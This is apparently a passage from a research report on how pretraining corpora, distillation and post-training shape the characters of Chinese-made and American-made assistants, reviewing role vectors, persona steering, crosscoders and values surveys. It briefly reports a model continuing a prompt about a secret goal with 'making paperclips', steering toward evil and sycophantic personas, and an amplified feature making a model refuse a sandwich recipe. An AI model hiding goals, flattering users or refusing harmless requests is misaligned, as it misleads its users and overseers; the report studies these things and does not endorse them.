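Chatbot answers have accumulated on the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers also deliberately add similar text to pretraining data. Bai and colleagues included instruction data (tasks paired with good answers) in the pretraining of the first Qwen, a Chinese model, and Yang and colleagues did the same for Qwen2. Qwen2.5 models wrote some of the text for Qwen3, including instructions and questions with answers. The American chipmaker NVIDIA publishes data in the style of fine-tuning examples for others to mix into pretraining. One set of coding examples from that release supplied 12% of the training tokens in *dQwen3.5* (2026).

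A Qwen base model was therefore trained on a lot of assistant-style text, as Fortier and colleagues suspected. Bladon and Bent suspect something similar of Zhipu's GLM 4 base model, which behaved unlike the other base models they tested.

Marks and colleagues count real and fictional AI systems among the characters that a model learns during pretraining. They began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. So text about AI can influence the assistant's character. By the same reasoning, thousands of transcripts of a real, mostly helpful chatbot probably influence it too.

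These transcripts could matter far more than their share of the corpus suggests. Suppose one document in 1,000 is a transcript of a particular chatbot, and one in 20,000 is some other text in which user and assistant turns alternate. When a prompt has that layout, the odds are 20 to 1 that the chatbot is speaking. Even if the other 99.9% of the corpus were in Chinese for one model and in English for another, both would start out playing the same chatbot. The rest of the corpus would then matter mainly for questions the transcripts don't cover.

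Chatbot text in both corpora could hide much of the difference between them, as the earlier example of the professional and the spokesman shows. Take the same two corpora, with odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, and add to each four times as much chatbot text as it has text about these two characters. If the chatbot always behaves like the professional, the professional's share becomes 98% in corpus A and 82% in corpus B. Both models would then play the professional by default, before any post-training, and the gap between them in log-odds would shrink from 4.39 to 2.38. A sensitive test could still detect the gap, but researchers would have to predict the smaller value.

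Some developers try to remove machine-written text. Alibaba said it cut back social media and e-commerce text in Qwen2.5 partly because of repetitive and machine-generated content, and DeepSeek filtered out auto-generated and templated web pages for V4. Neither the Qwen2.5 report nor The Decoder's account gives the amount of assistant text that remained.

In an open corpus, researchers can search for stock phrases such as "as an AI language model", though this misses answers if people have edited those phrases out. They can also compare pages collected before and after ChatGPT's release. The cleanest solution is probably to train small models only on text from before late 2022, which removes nearly all modern assistant transcripts but leaves in older chatbots and science fiction about robots.

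### Text from other companies' models

Assistant transcripts from the web mostly end up in a corpus by accident, but developers also use models, sometimes other companies' models, to write or select text for a corpus. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of which are rephrased web pages. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mixture. Rephrasing keeps much of a page's content but may replace the writer's voice with the model's. If an American and a Chinese developer used the same model to rephrase their web pages, their corpora would become more alike even if they had no pages in common.

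A model can also influence a corpus without writing any of it. For Trillion 7B, the developers had Alibaba's Qwen-72B-Instruct score the quality of a million documents per language, then trained a small model to predict those scores and applied it to the whole corpus. They kept the top 80% of English documents and the top 50% in other languages. They therefore kept Korean text that a Chinese company's assistant would have rated highly. Filtering likely influences a corpus much less than rewriting does, but if many developers score documents with the same model, it shifts their corpora in the same direction.

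Distillation mostly happens in post-training, and the evidence for it varies in quality. Researchers in Shanghai reported that they had trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1, so there is little doubt about that case. DeepSeek's case is less clear. Anthropic has accused it of large-scale copying, and Liu (2026), in *China’s AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*, reports that OpenAI has made a similar accusation. The Decoder found no confirmation in DeepSeek's report on V4, but a company would be unlikely to volunteer it.

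The V4 report describes distillation within DeepSeek. The company trained more than ten specialised models, for mathematics, code and other skills, and then trained a single model to learn from all of them. Alibaba likewise trained its smaller Qwen3 assistants on the outputs of larger ones. Distillation within a company brings in no outside character unless the teacher model already had one. But because the small Qwen3 assistants partly copy the large ones, results from different sizes of Qwen3 should not count as independent.

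*STEMMA* found that some models misstate who made them. Distillation could cause this, but so could transcripts on the web that contain another company's name. A base model trained on thousands of chatbot answers that appear next to ChatGPT's name may identify the assistant in a new conversation as ChatGPT. A model that names its maker correctly may still have been distilled, because a developer can delete the teacher's name from the training examples or add a few examples that give the correct name.

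It is more informative to ask both the base model and the finished assistant, many times and in several languages. If the base model already names OpenAI when prompted in a chat format, some of the contamination came from the pretraining corpus. If only the finished assistant does, post-training is the more likely source.

The stage matters because distillation in post-training can make two assistants behave alike while leaving their base models unchanged. Comparing the base models, or running a reversal test, could then still show the influence of the corpora. When another company's text enters the pretraining corpus, the base models become more alike, so comparing them would understate how much the human-written text matters.

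### A checklist for accepting a model

No Qwen or DeepSeek model in the table meets all of these conditions. Researchers can still use these models to compare Chinese-made and American-made assistants, but any difference between them would be weak evidence about the corpus. OLMo 3 and Apertus come much closer to meeting the conditions, and small models that researchers train themselves can meet all of them.

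- Anyone can download both the base model and the assistant made from it. Qwen publishes a base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example. Alibaba's flagship Qwen4-Max fails here, because the company kept its weights (the trained network itself) private, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model are available, but a tester would also need its base version.
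- The description of the corpus applies to that exact model, including any later stages of pretraining. Qwen3's second stage, for instance, used about 5 trillion tokens with a higher proportion of science, code and synthetic text.
- Researchers have marked every language share as disclosed, estimated or unknown. They do not fill in an unknown share from the developer's nationality, and they do not treat an estimate from the tokenizer as a measurement of the corpus.
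- Someone has counted the kinds of speaker that the prediction is about, either in the whole corpus or in a large enough sample.
- The researchers know roughly how much assistant text the corpus contains, especially in a chat layout, and when the developer collected the web pages.
- They have a list of the models that wrote, rephrased or scored any of the text, and can check whether the other model in the comparison shares any of them.
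- They know where the post-training examples came from, or can replace the post-training with their own. They have also asked the base model and the assistant who made them.
- The model is about the same size as the one it will be compared with. Otherwise the larger one may simply have retained more of what it read.

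## Measuring which characters a model can play

To learn about corpora from the models trained on them, researchers also need to measure the characters each model can play, using a method that works across architectures. Reading a model's answers helps, but it mostly reveals the default character. Much of the recent work instead examines activations, the several thousand numbers a network computes at each layer for every token it reads or writes.

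### Role vectors

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters of three post-trained models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They worked in six steps:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from *consultant* and *gamer* to *oracle* and *hive*. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role.
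2. They put together 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
3. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, which makes 1,200 responses per role.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. A response that mentioned being an AI could count as partial at most. Full and partial versions of a role counted separately, and a version needed at least ten responses to stay in.
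5. For each version that remained, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of its responses. The result is a role vector.
6. They subtracted the average of all the role vectors from each one and ran a principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on.

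This produced 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. A few directions account for most of the differences among each model's vectors. Four components cover 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. To locate the default assistant, Lu and colleagues asked the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none. The assistant's average activation lay almost at the end of the first component, only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components it lay somewhere in the middle. They then defined the Assistant Axis as

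Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the fully played role vectors

This direction is close to the first component. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

The axis also affects behaviour. When Qwen was assigned the role of an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. After Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. The three models share the axis, but they adopted different characters when pushed this way. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, Gemma favoured non-human characters, and Llama adopted human and non-human characters equally often.

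### How alike the three models are

Each network arranges its activations in its own way, so comparing two networks number by number is pointless. Lu and colleagues instead measured how closely each role vector lined up with a component in each model, then correlated these values between models. They repeated the procedure with 240 traits, such as *calm* and *flippant*, in place of roles.

| Component | Qwen with Llama | Gemma with the other two |
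|---|---|---|
| Roles, first | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Roles, second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Roles, third | 0.56 | Close to 0 |
| Traits, first | Above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
| Traits, second | 0.86 | Above 0.70 |
| Traits, third | 0.91 | Above 0.72 |

The match on the first component is good evidence that the models share the same broad distinction between assistant-like and fantastical characters, but a correlation of 0.92 is still compatible with large differences within each group. In an invented example, half the roles are professionals that score around +1 and half are mythical creatures that score around −1. Within each half, scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently between the two models. The correlation between the models is then 1 / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.92, even though they share only the distinction between professionals and mythical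 creatures. A test of corpora also needs to measure whether models score the professionals similarly relative to one another, because the helpful expert and the official spokesman both belong to that group.

The later role components differ between models, but the differences don't match a divide between Chinese and American corpora, since Llama's components resemble Qwen's more than Gemma's. Some of the mismatch may come from the order of the components. The analysis ranks directions by how much the roles vary along them, so Gemma's counterpart to Llama's third component could be its fifth. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring the similarity between every pair of roles within each model, then correlating those similarities between models.

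The default assistants also have different traits, though all three are close to the role of *generalist*. The traits closest to Gemma's default include *calm*, *methodical* and *structuralist*, while Qwen's include *pensive*, *educational* and *meticulous*, and Llama's include *strategic*, *patient* and *diplomatic*. The persona-transfer account predicts roughly this kind of difference in traits that post-training leaves open. But these traits are only the top few entries in long rankings, and each company's post-training could easily explain the differences.

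Other comparisons found both similarities and differences between models. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found broadly similar relationships between personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and two Qwen3.5 models. In all four, the vector for neuroticism pointed away from those for conscientiousness and extraversion, though the traits were more strongly correlated with each other in the Qwen models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) suggests that findings from Gemma may not generalise. In Gemma 3 27B, a direction that tracked which tasks the assistant preferred also worked when the model played other characters. In Qwen 3.5 122B, such a direction did not transfer at all between the default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. That Qwen model is also much larger and has a different architecture, so the corpus is only one possible reason for the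 difference.

Role vectors measure the first of the four meanings of "available", prompting, and they measure it loosely. A role gets a vector whether 10 or all 1,200 of its responses succeed, so the map does not show how readily a model plays each character. The success rates, which this method discards, would be more useful than the vectors for testing the strong claim that a character's share of the corpus sets its starting odds.

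*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes roles, which an assistant can play without changing its values, from personas, which are stable characters with values of their own. An assistant asked to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed further into the character complies. Many of the 275 role vectors may therefore represent the Assistant playing a role rather than separate personas. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a small set of underlying directions promising but limited, because it comes from one study of fairly small open models.

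### Do base models have the same map?

Of the three models, only Gemma had a public base version. Lu and colleagues gave base Gemma the responses that its post-trained version had written, recorded the activations, and repeated the analysis. The first three components matched those of the post-trained model with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. They conclude that base models probably already have these axes from the pretraining corpus.

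This check is weaker than it looks, because base Gemma only read text written by a post-trained model and never had to play a role itself. A pirate's speech differs from a consultant's in vocabulary and tone no matter which model reads it. Beckmann and Butlin held Qwen 3 32B near the Assistant end of the axis while it wrote its own replies, and found that this hardly changed its activations while it read the user's messages. They suggest that the axis describes the user during those messages. Base Gemma may likewise have represented the text's apparent author. This would show that it can recognise a character, which it needs to do in order to play one, but not how well or how readily it plays it.

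Individual role vectors matched even better between the two versions of Gemma, with similarities above 0.99, but this figure needs a baseline because averages over long responses usually have much in common, so even vectors for two different roles might score highly. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) addresses this problem in Qwen2.5 by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that directions in which all text varies a lot no longer dominate. The direction for a misaligned character still overlapped between the base and post-trained models, but the shared part that affected behaviour was smaller than the raw similarities suggested. The paper does not claim that this direction comes from ordinary pretraining text, because modern corpora may contain text written by models that had already been aligned.

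Lu and colleagues ran a better test, in which base models wrote the text. They took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" 400 times at each steering strength. With stronger steering towards the Assistant end, more of the speakers were therapists and consultants, more called themselves friendly, kind or helpful, and fewer described a religious purpose. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

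Both base models thus associated the axis with helpful people before any post-training. This supports the persona selection model's account of where the Assistant comes from. The experiment doesn't test whether a different corpus would produce a different Assistant, since both models come from American companies and it included no Qwen base model.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues had base models write all the text themselves, so their study of persona vectors avoids the weakness of the Gemma check. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts. The team therefore described a character called Alex in the third person, as someone who means to cause harm, for example, and had the model continue a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. Twenty situations in five phrasings gave 100 continuations per trait. A judge model scored each continuation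 from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team discarded those that fell short on either. The persona vector is the difference between two averages:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average activation over continuations that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average over continuations about an opposite character. To steer a model, the team changed each activation h at one layer to

h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

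where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c is the strength. With c at 0.5, the push is half as long as a typical activation. The scale of activations changes a lot during pretraining, so without μ the same push could be strong at one stage and negligible at another.

Steering has moderate effects. In one test of the evil trait, continuations scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 without steering. Vectors extracted from descriptions of a character raised the average by 12.8 points, those from dialogue by 9.9, and those from stories by 12.2. The similar results across the three kinds of text suggest that the vectors capture more than a writing format.

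The vectors were usable within 0.22% of pretraining in OLMo-3-7B and within 1.4% in Apertus-8B. Both figures are the latest points at which the vectors could have formed, so they don't show that Apertus learned characters more slowly. The 1.4% version of Apertus is the earliest its developers released, and it already had persona vectors, so outsiders can't check how much earlier they formed. OLMo-3 has earlier public versions, but the earliest ones could not write the coherent, in-character text that the method needs to compute its averages. To compare how fast models learn a character from two corpora, researchers would need versions of both models saved after the same small number of tokens, and both would have to be able to write coherently in character by then.

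The early OLMo-3 vectors that still work on the finished assistant differ greatly from their final form. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. During post-training, supervised fine-tuning mainly weakened the impoliteness effect, and only preference training weakened the evil and sycophantic effects. Unlike the early OLMo-3 vectors, Apertus evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

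Evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour are all common in human writing, so finding them in two models does little to distinguish their corpora. But the traits developed at different rates in OLMo-3, where the evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this order to how common and how simple each trait is in the text, but leave the question of which parts of the data matter to later work. Both corpora are open, so researchers could count how often each trait appears and check whether the counts predict the strength of the vectors. This would test the strong claim more directly than any existing work on released assistants.

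### Comparing Llama and Qwen feature by feature

With persona vectors, researchers have to choose the traits in advance. A crosscoder can also find differences that nobody thought to look for. It takes the activations of two models on the same text and learns a dictionary of features that can rebuild both. Each shared feature is a pair of directions, one in each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* added sections for features that belong to only one model:

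Llama's activation ≈ shared features + Llama-only features

Qwen's activation ≈ shared features + Qwen-only features

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no counterpart in the other language. Without features reserved for each model, a crosscoder tends to treat differences between the models as loose matches, because features that help rebuild both models' activations reduce its error the most. The researchers trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using a mixture of web pages and chat logs.

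The shared section let them translate trait vectors from Llama to Qwen. For each vector, they found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, giving closer matches more weight. No single feature would have been enough, since the best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users in much the same way as the original did in Llama.

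The exclusive sections contained political features. One in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered more truthfully when the researchers suppressed this feature and wrote propaganda when they amplified it. Narrower Qwen features concerned the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and the claim that Chinese loans are a debt trap. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made Llama assert American superiority, and suppressing it had no noticeable effect. Over 30 prompts, each of the two main features strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

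The Party feature turned up in all five training runs of the crosscoder, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. The first result looks solid, but "exclusive" means only that Llama has no direct counterpart to Qwen's direction. Llama may still be able to predict what a Party spokesman would say. Most of the exclusive features also matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological ones. The political features are therefore weak evidence of how much the two models' characters differ overall.

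They are even weaker evidence about the corpora, because both models had already been post-trained. Anthropic states that the method does not show whether a feature was deliberately trained or emerged from the data. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, suggests that post-training can produce features exclusive to one model. GPT-OSS had one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. When the researchers amplified it, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Few people on the web decline requests on copyright grounds, so this feature very probably comes from OpenAI's post-training.

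The DeepSeek model had a Party feature like Qwen's, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it is not evidence from a second corpus. The feature could come from the pretraining text the two models share, or from post-training at two companies under the same political restrictions. Researchers could narrow this down by training a crosscoder on the base versions of Qwen and Llama, since any Party feature found there would have to predate post-training. Comparing base Qwen with its own post-trained version seems simpler but may be less reliable, because *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that the method performed poorly on such pairs in preliminary experiments.

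### English prompts

Researchers ran all these comparisons mainly in English, which could make the models look more alike than they are. The training data for Chinese-made and American-made models may include much of the same English web text. English prompts would then mostly bring out characters from that shared text and miss characters that are common only in Chinese text.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, show that the Assistant Axis depends on the language used to extract it. They extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions. Two separate extractions in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969. The axes for the other languages had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English one, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

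Random variation explains little of this. Two extractions in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so even if the true Swahili and English axes were identical, we would expect a measured similarity of about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. The similarity was generally higher for languages with more pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. We would expect this if a model learns a somewhat separate assistant from each language's text, though post-training data also varies by language.

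Chinese was the exception. Although it has one of the larger shares of Common Crawl, its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, the lowest of any language with plentiful text. Its similarity to the remaining languages averaged 0.509, while theirs to one another averaged 0.785. The assistant was also further from the other roles in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may include a component that the English one lacks, perhaps rule-following, which could be related to how Qwen handles political topics in Chinese. They cite a tool that translates directions into words. The short list it gives for the assistant end of the Chinese axis includes "adherence", but also two sexual terms, so this evidence is weak.

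In most languages, including English, the other end of the axis was close to Chinese literary words such as those for "eternal" and "forever". In Chinese, it was close to casual English words such as "guys" and "funny". Part of what the method measures may therefore be a shift in language or register that has little to do with character. Yoo and colleagues found the general trend in Gemma and Llama too, but discuss the Chinese exception only for Qwen. If Chinese also stands out in Gemma and Llama, something about the language or the translated prompts is probably responsible. If it stands out only in Qwen, Qwen's training is the likelier cause.

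Large differences in direction can also have small effects on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues prompted the model to play an amoral chatbot and pushed its activations away from the Assistant end of the axis. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) likewise found that personality traits can carry over between language versions of a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues that showed a trait, then added the resulting weight change to a Korean version of the same model. However, both versions began from the same pretraining, so this does not test a change of corpus.

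### A role list written by Claude

Claude, an American assistant, helped write the roles and system prompts, which could also make the models look more similar than they are. All three models received the same descriptions of the same characters, so if Qwen has a distinctive character that Claude didn't include, the map won't show it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

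The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, makes this worse. If Qwen's portrayal of an *elder* differs from Claude's description, the judge may not classify it as an elder, and it is then excluded from the average. The filter therefore removes some of the differences that a comparison of corpora is meant to find. Translating the list of characters does not help much, because the list still includes a genie and a shaman and lacks a county official.

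Chinese speakers could fill some of these gaps by writing a list of roles in Chinese, without help from a language model. They could take a random sample of Chinese text, note who is speaking, and write a role for each common kind of speaker. The list might include a state-media commentator, a neighbourhood committee volunteer, a cram-school teacher and a web novel hero who trains to become immortal. It should also include several kinds of official and several kinds of expert, so that separating very different roles, such as consultants and ghosts, would not be enough to produce a high correlation.

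Researchers could then test Qwen and Llama on both lists in both languages, and have Chinese and English speakers check the judge's decisions. If English prompts hide a difference between the models, the two should agree less when the same roles are given in Chinese. If Claude's choice of characters hides it, they should agree less on the Chinese list in either language.

Lower agreement could also mean that Llama writes worse Chinese, or that it was trained on too few web novels to play their heroes well. Both would be effects of the corpus on skill and knowledge rather than on values. Researchers should therefore compare how often each model plays each role successfully, and repeat the extraction to measure how consistent each model's results are. The most informative roles would be ones both models play fluently but with different values, such as an official who answers a complaint. If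 the base models also differ on those roles when they write their own text, post-training cannot be the cause of the difference.

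## Comparing Chinese-made and American-made assistants as released

The easiest way to look for an effect of the corpus is to ask assistants from Chinese and American companies the same questions. The answers are only weak evidence about the corpus, but researchers have run this test many times, and any explanation of where assistants' characters come from has to fit the results.

### Twenty assistants and two questionnaires

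Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten assistants from each country. The Chinese-made ones included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and the American-made ones included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4. Each assistant answered two sets of questions:

- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them.
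- The other set was 19 items from the World Values Survey, which ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 to 10.

The researchers asked the questions in English or Chinese. They told the assistant that it was Chinese or American, or said nothing about its nationality. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times and averaged the ratings. They then compared each assistant with 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the moral questionnaire, and with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the values survey.

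For each comparison, they rescaled both sets of ratings to the same average and spread, then took the cosine similarity, which is then the same as an ordinary correlation. It shows whether a person and an assistant favour the same items, and is not affected by any habit of giving high or low ratings throughout.

The main analysis assigned no nationality, and compared Chinese people with answers in Chinese and Americans with answers in English. It fitted this formula:

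similarity = constant + a × N + b × O + c × N × O

N is +0.5 for a Chinese person and −0.5 for an American, and O codes the assistant's country of origin the same way. On the values survey, a was −0.30 and c was 0.03. American-made assistants were therefore 0.315 closer to Americans than to Chinese people, and Chinese-made assistants were 0.285 closer. On the moral questionnaire, a was about −0.18 and c was indistinguishable from zero. All twenty assistants resembled Americans more than they resembled Chinese people.

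The language of the questions mattered more than the developer's country. When Haslett and colleagues analysed all six conditions together, switching from English to Chinese narrowed the gap on the values survey by about 0.08. Telling the assistant that it was Chinese instead of American had nearly the same effect, while using a Chinese-made assistant narrowed it by less than 0.02. Using a Chinese-made assistant also had an effect on the moral questionnaire in this analysis, but it narrowed the gap by less than 0.01.

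### How solid the American lean is

Five assistants (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5) refused to answer some values-survey items, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 runs. The researchers left them out of the main values-survey analysis, which therefore covers eight Chinese-made and seven American-made assistants. More of them answered when given a nationality, so the analysis of all six conditions excludes only GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 and Yi-34B. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 are missing from both analyses, so the values-survey results cover at most 18 assistants.

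The effect of origin is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The regression counts every pairing of a person with an assistant as a separate observation, for a total of over 77,000, but origin varies across only 15 assistants. If one or two companies had made different choices, an effect of 0.03 could easily disappear or double.

On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This can happen if Chinese respondents disagree more among themselves. Suppose that individual Americans correlate at 0.5 with the American average, individual Chinese people at 0.3 with the Chinese average, and the two averages at 0.7 with each other. Individual Americans would then correlate at about 0.35 with the Chinese average, more than the 0.3 for individual Chinese people. Some of the assistants'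 lean toward Americans on this questionnaire may therefore only mean that Americans are easier to match. This can't explain all of it, because the lean was substantially larger for each of the twenty assistants than for the Chinese average. The values survey did not have this problem.

An assistant can also resemble Americans more than Chinese people without resembling Americans closely. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten basic values. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most of the models were further than that from even the nearest country. If assistants have an unusual set of values of their own, those values may just happen to be nearer to America's than to China's.

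The results also depend on how researchers collect answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models. When Mistral's model explained its reasoning and he sampled many answers, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he took the single most likely continuation, the difference rose to 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Haslett and colleagues used the better method, repeated sampling, but accepted only a bare number as an answer. Since they treated all the assistants alike, this restriction probably affects the size of the lean more than the comparison between countries.

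A few items account for much of the assistants' lean toward American answers. Removing the care statements shrank the gap on the moral questionnaire by about a third, because Americans and assistants rated them highly while Chinese people gave them average ratings. On the values survey, assistants and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese people were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. Chinese-made assistants rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American-made ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had picked up Chinese respondents' views.

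### Studies that found a national difference

*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that Chinese models lean towards collectivism and English-language models towards individualism. The researchers gave 472 dilemmas in Chinese, written mainly with GPT-3.5, to two Chinese models (ChatGLM2-6B and Ernie) and two American ones (GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro). Each dilemma had two options linked to moral principles, which the researchers ranked using the models' choices. Public safety and social order ranked high for Ernie, and respect for individual wishes ranked high for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 3. Gemini gave the top rating 89% of the time and Ernie 3%, which Liu and colleagues linked to an emphasis on moderation in Chinese culture.

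Their study can't show which country's people a model resembles more, because its only respondents were 30 Chinese university students. The two American models matched the students' choices best. ChatGLM matched the students' ranking of principles best, but the ranking left out choices that a model was unsure about, and ChatGLM gave the lowest certainty rating 43% of the time. Low certainty may also reflect limited ability. When asked whether a word was moral and then asked the negated question, Ernie was consistent for 53% of words and GPT-3.5 for 84%. The study by Haslett and colleagues is much better evidence because it used newer models and respondents from both countries.

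Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, also concluded that models reflect their developers' countries. They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 whether they agreed with statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and scored the answers on six scales for comparing national cultures. On all six scales, the Chinese and American models differed in the same direction as people from the two countries. However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed, so it greatly exaggerates the difference between them. When Negru and colleagues used all the relevant statements, Qwen still resembled Chinese respondents, but DeepSeek scored close to the American models on acceptance of hierarchy and highest of the four on indulgence.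 A shared Chinese corpus can't easily explain a difference between Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Similarity outside questionnaires

The assistants also write similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* compared their responses to open-ended prompts and found that DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the developer's country made almost no difference. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

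*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for these scores. It found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study collected human answers, so we don't know how similar people's answers would have been.

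In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants differ more when they have to make practical decisions. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice questions in which each option reflected a different value, and gave them to five American and five Chinese models. For every pair of models, the rates at which they chose each value correlated at 0.99 or higher. The models looked less alike on a standard values questionnaire, where most pairs correlated above 0.85. The questionnaire answers predicted the practical choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32.

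But the average choices of 47 Americans also correlated at 0.99 with the models' choices. This suggests that some options were better advice than others. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote the options, and if their suggestions for "power" were usually unappealing, any sensible respondent would avoid them. A test like this could miss real differences between models.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. All ten gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in concrete dilemmas than on a questionnaire, and nine gave conformity lower priority. Averaged across all the values, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 expected by chance.

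*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks with software tools in which two values conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 ranked five moral values in the same order, with loyalty first and authority last. The exceptions did not divide Chinese models from American ones, as Grok 4.20 put authority first and GPT-5.4 Mini put care last. Dong and colleagues also found that changing the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, could shift a model's values as much as switching to another developer's model. The harness may therefore be the reason two companies' agents behave differently.

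### Four explanations for the similarity

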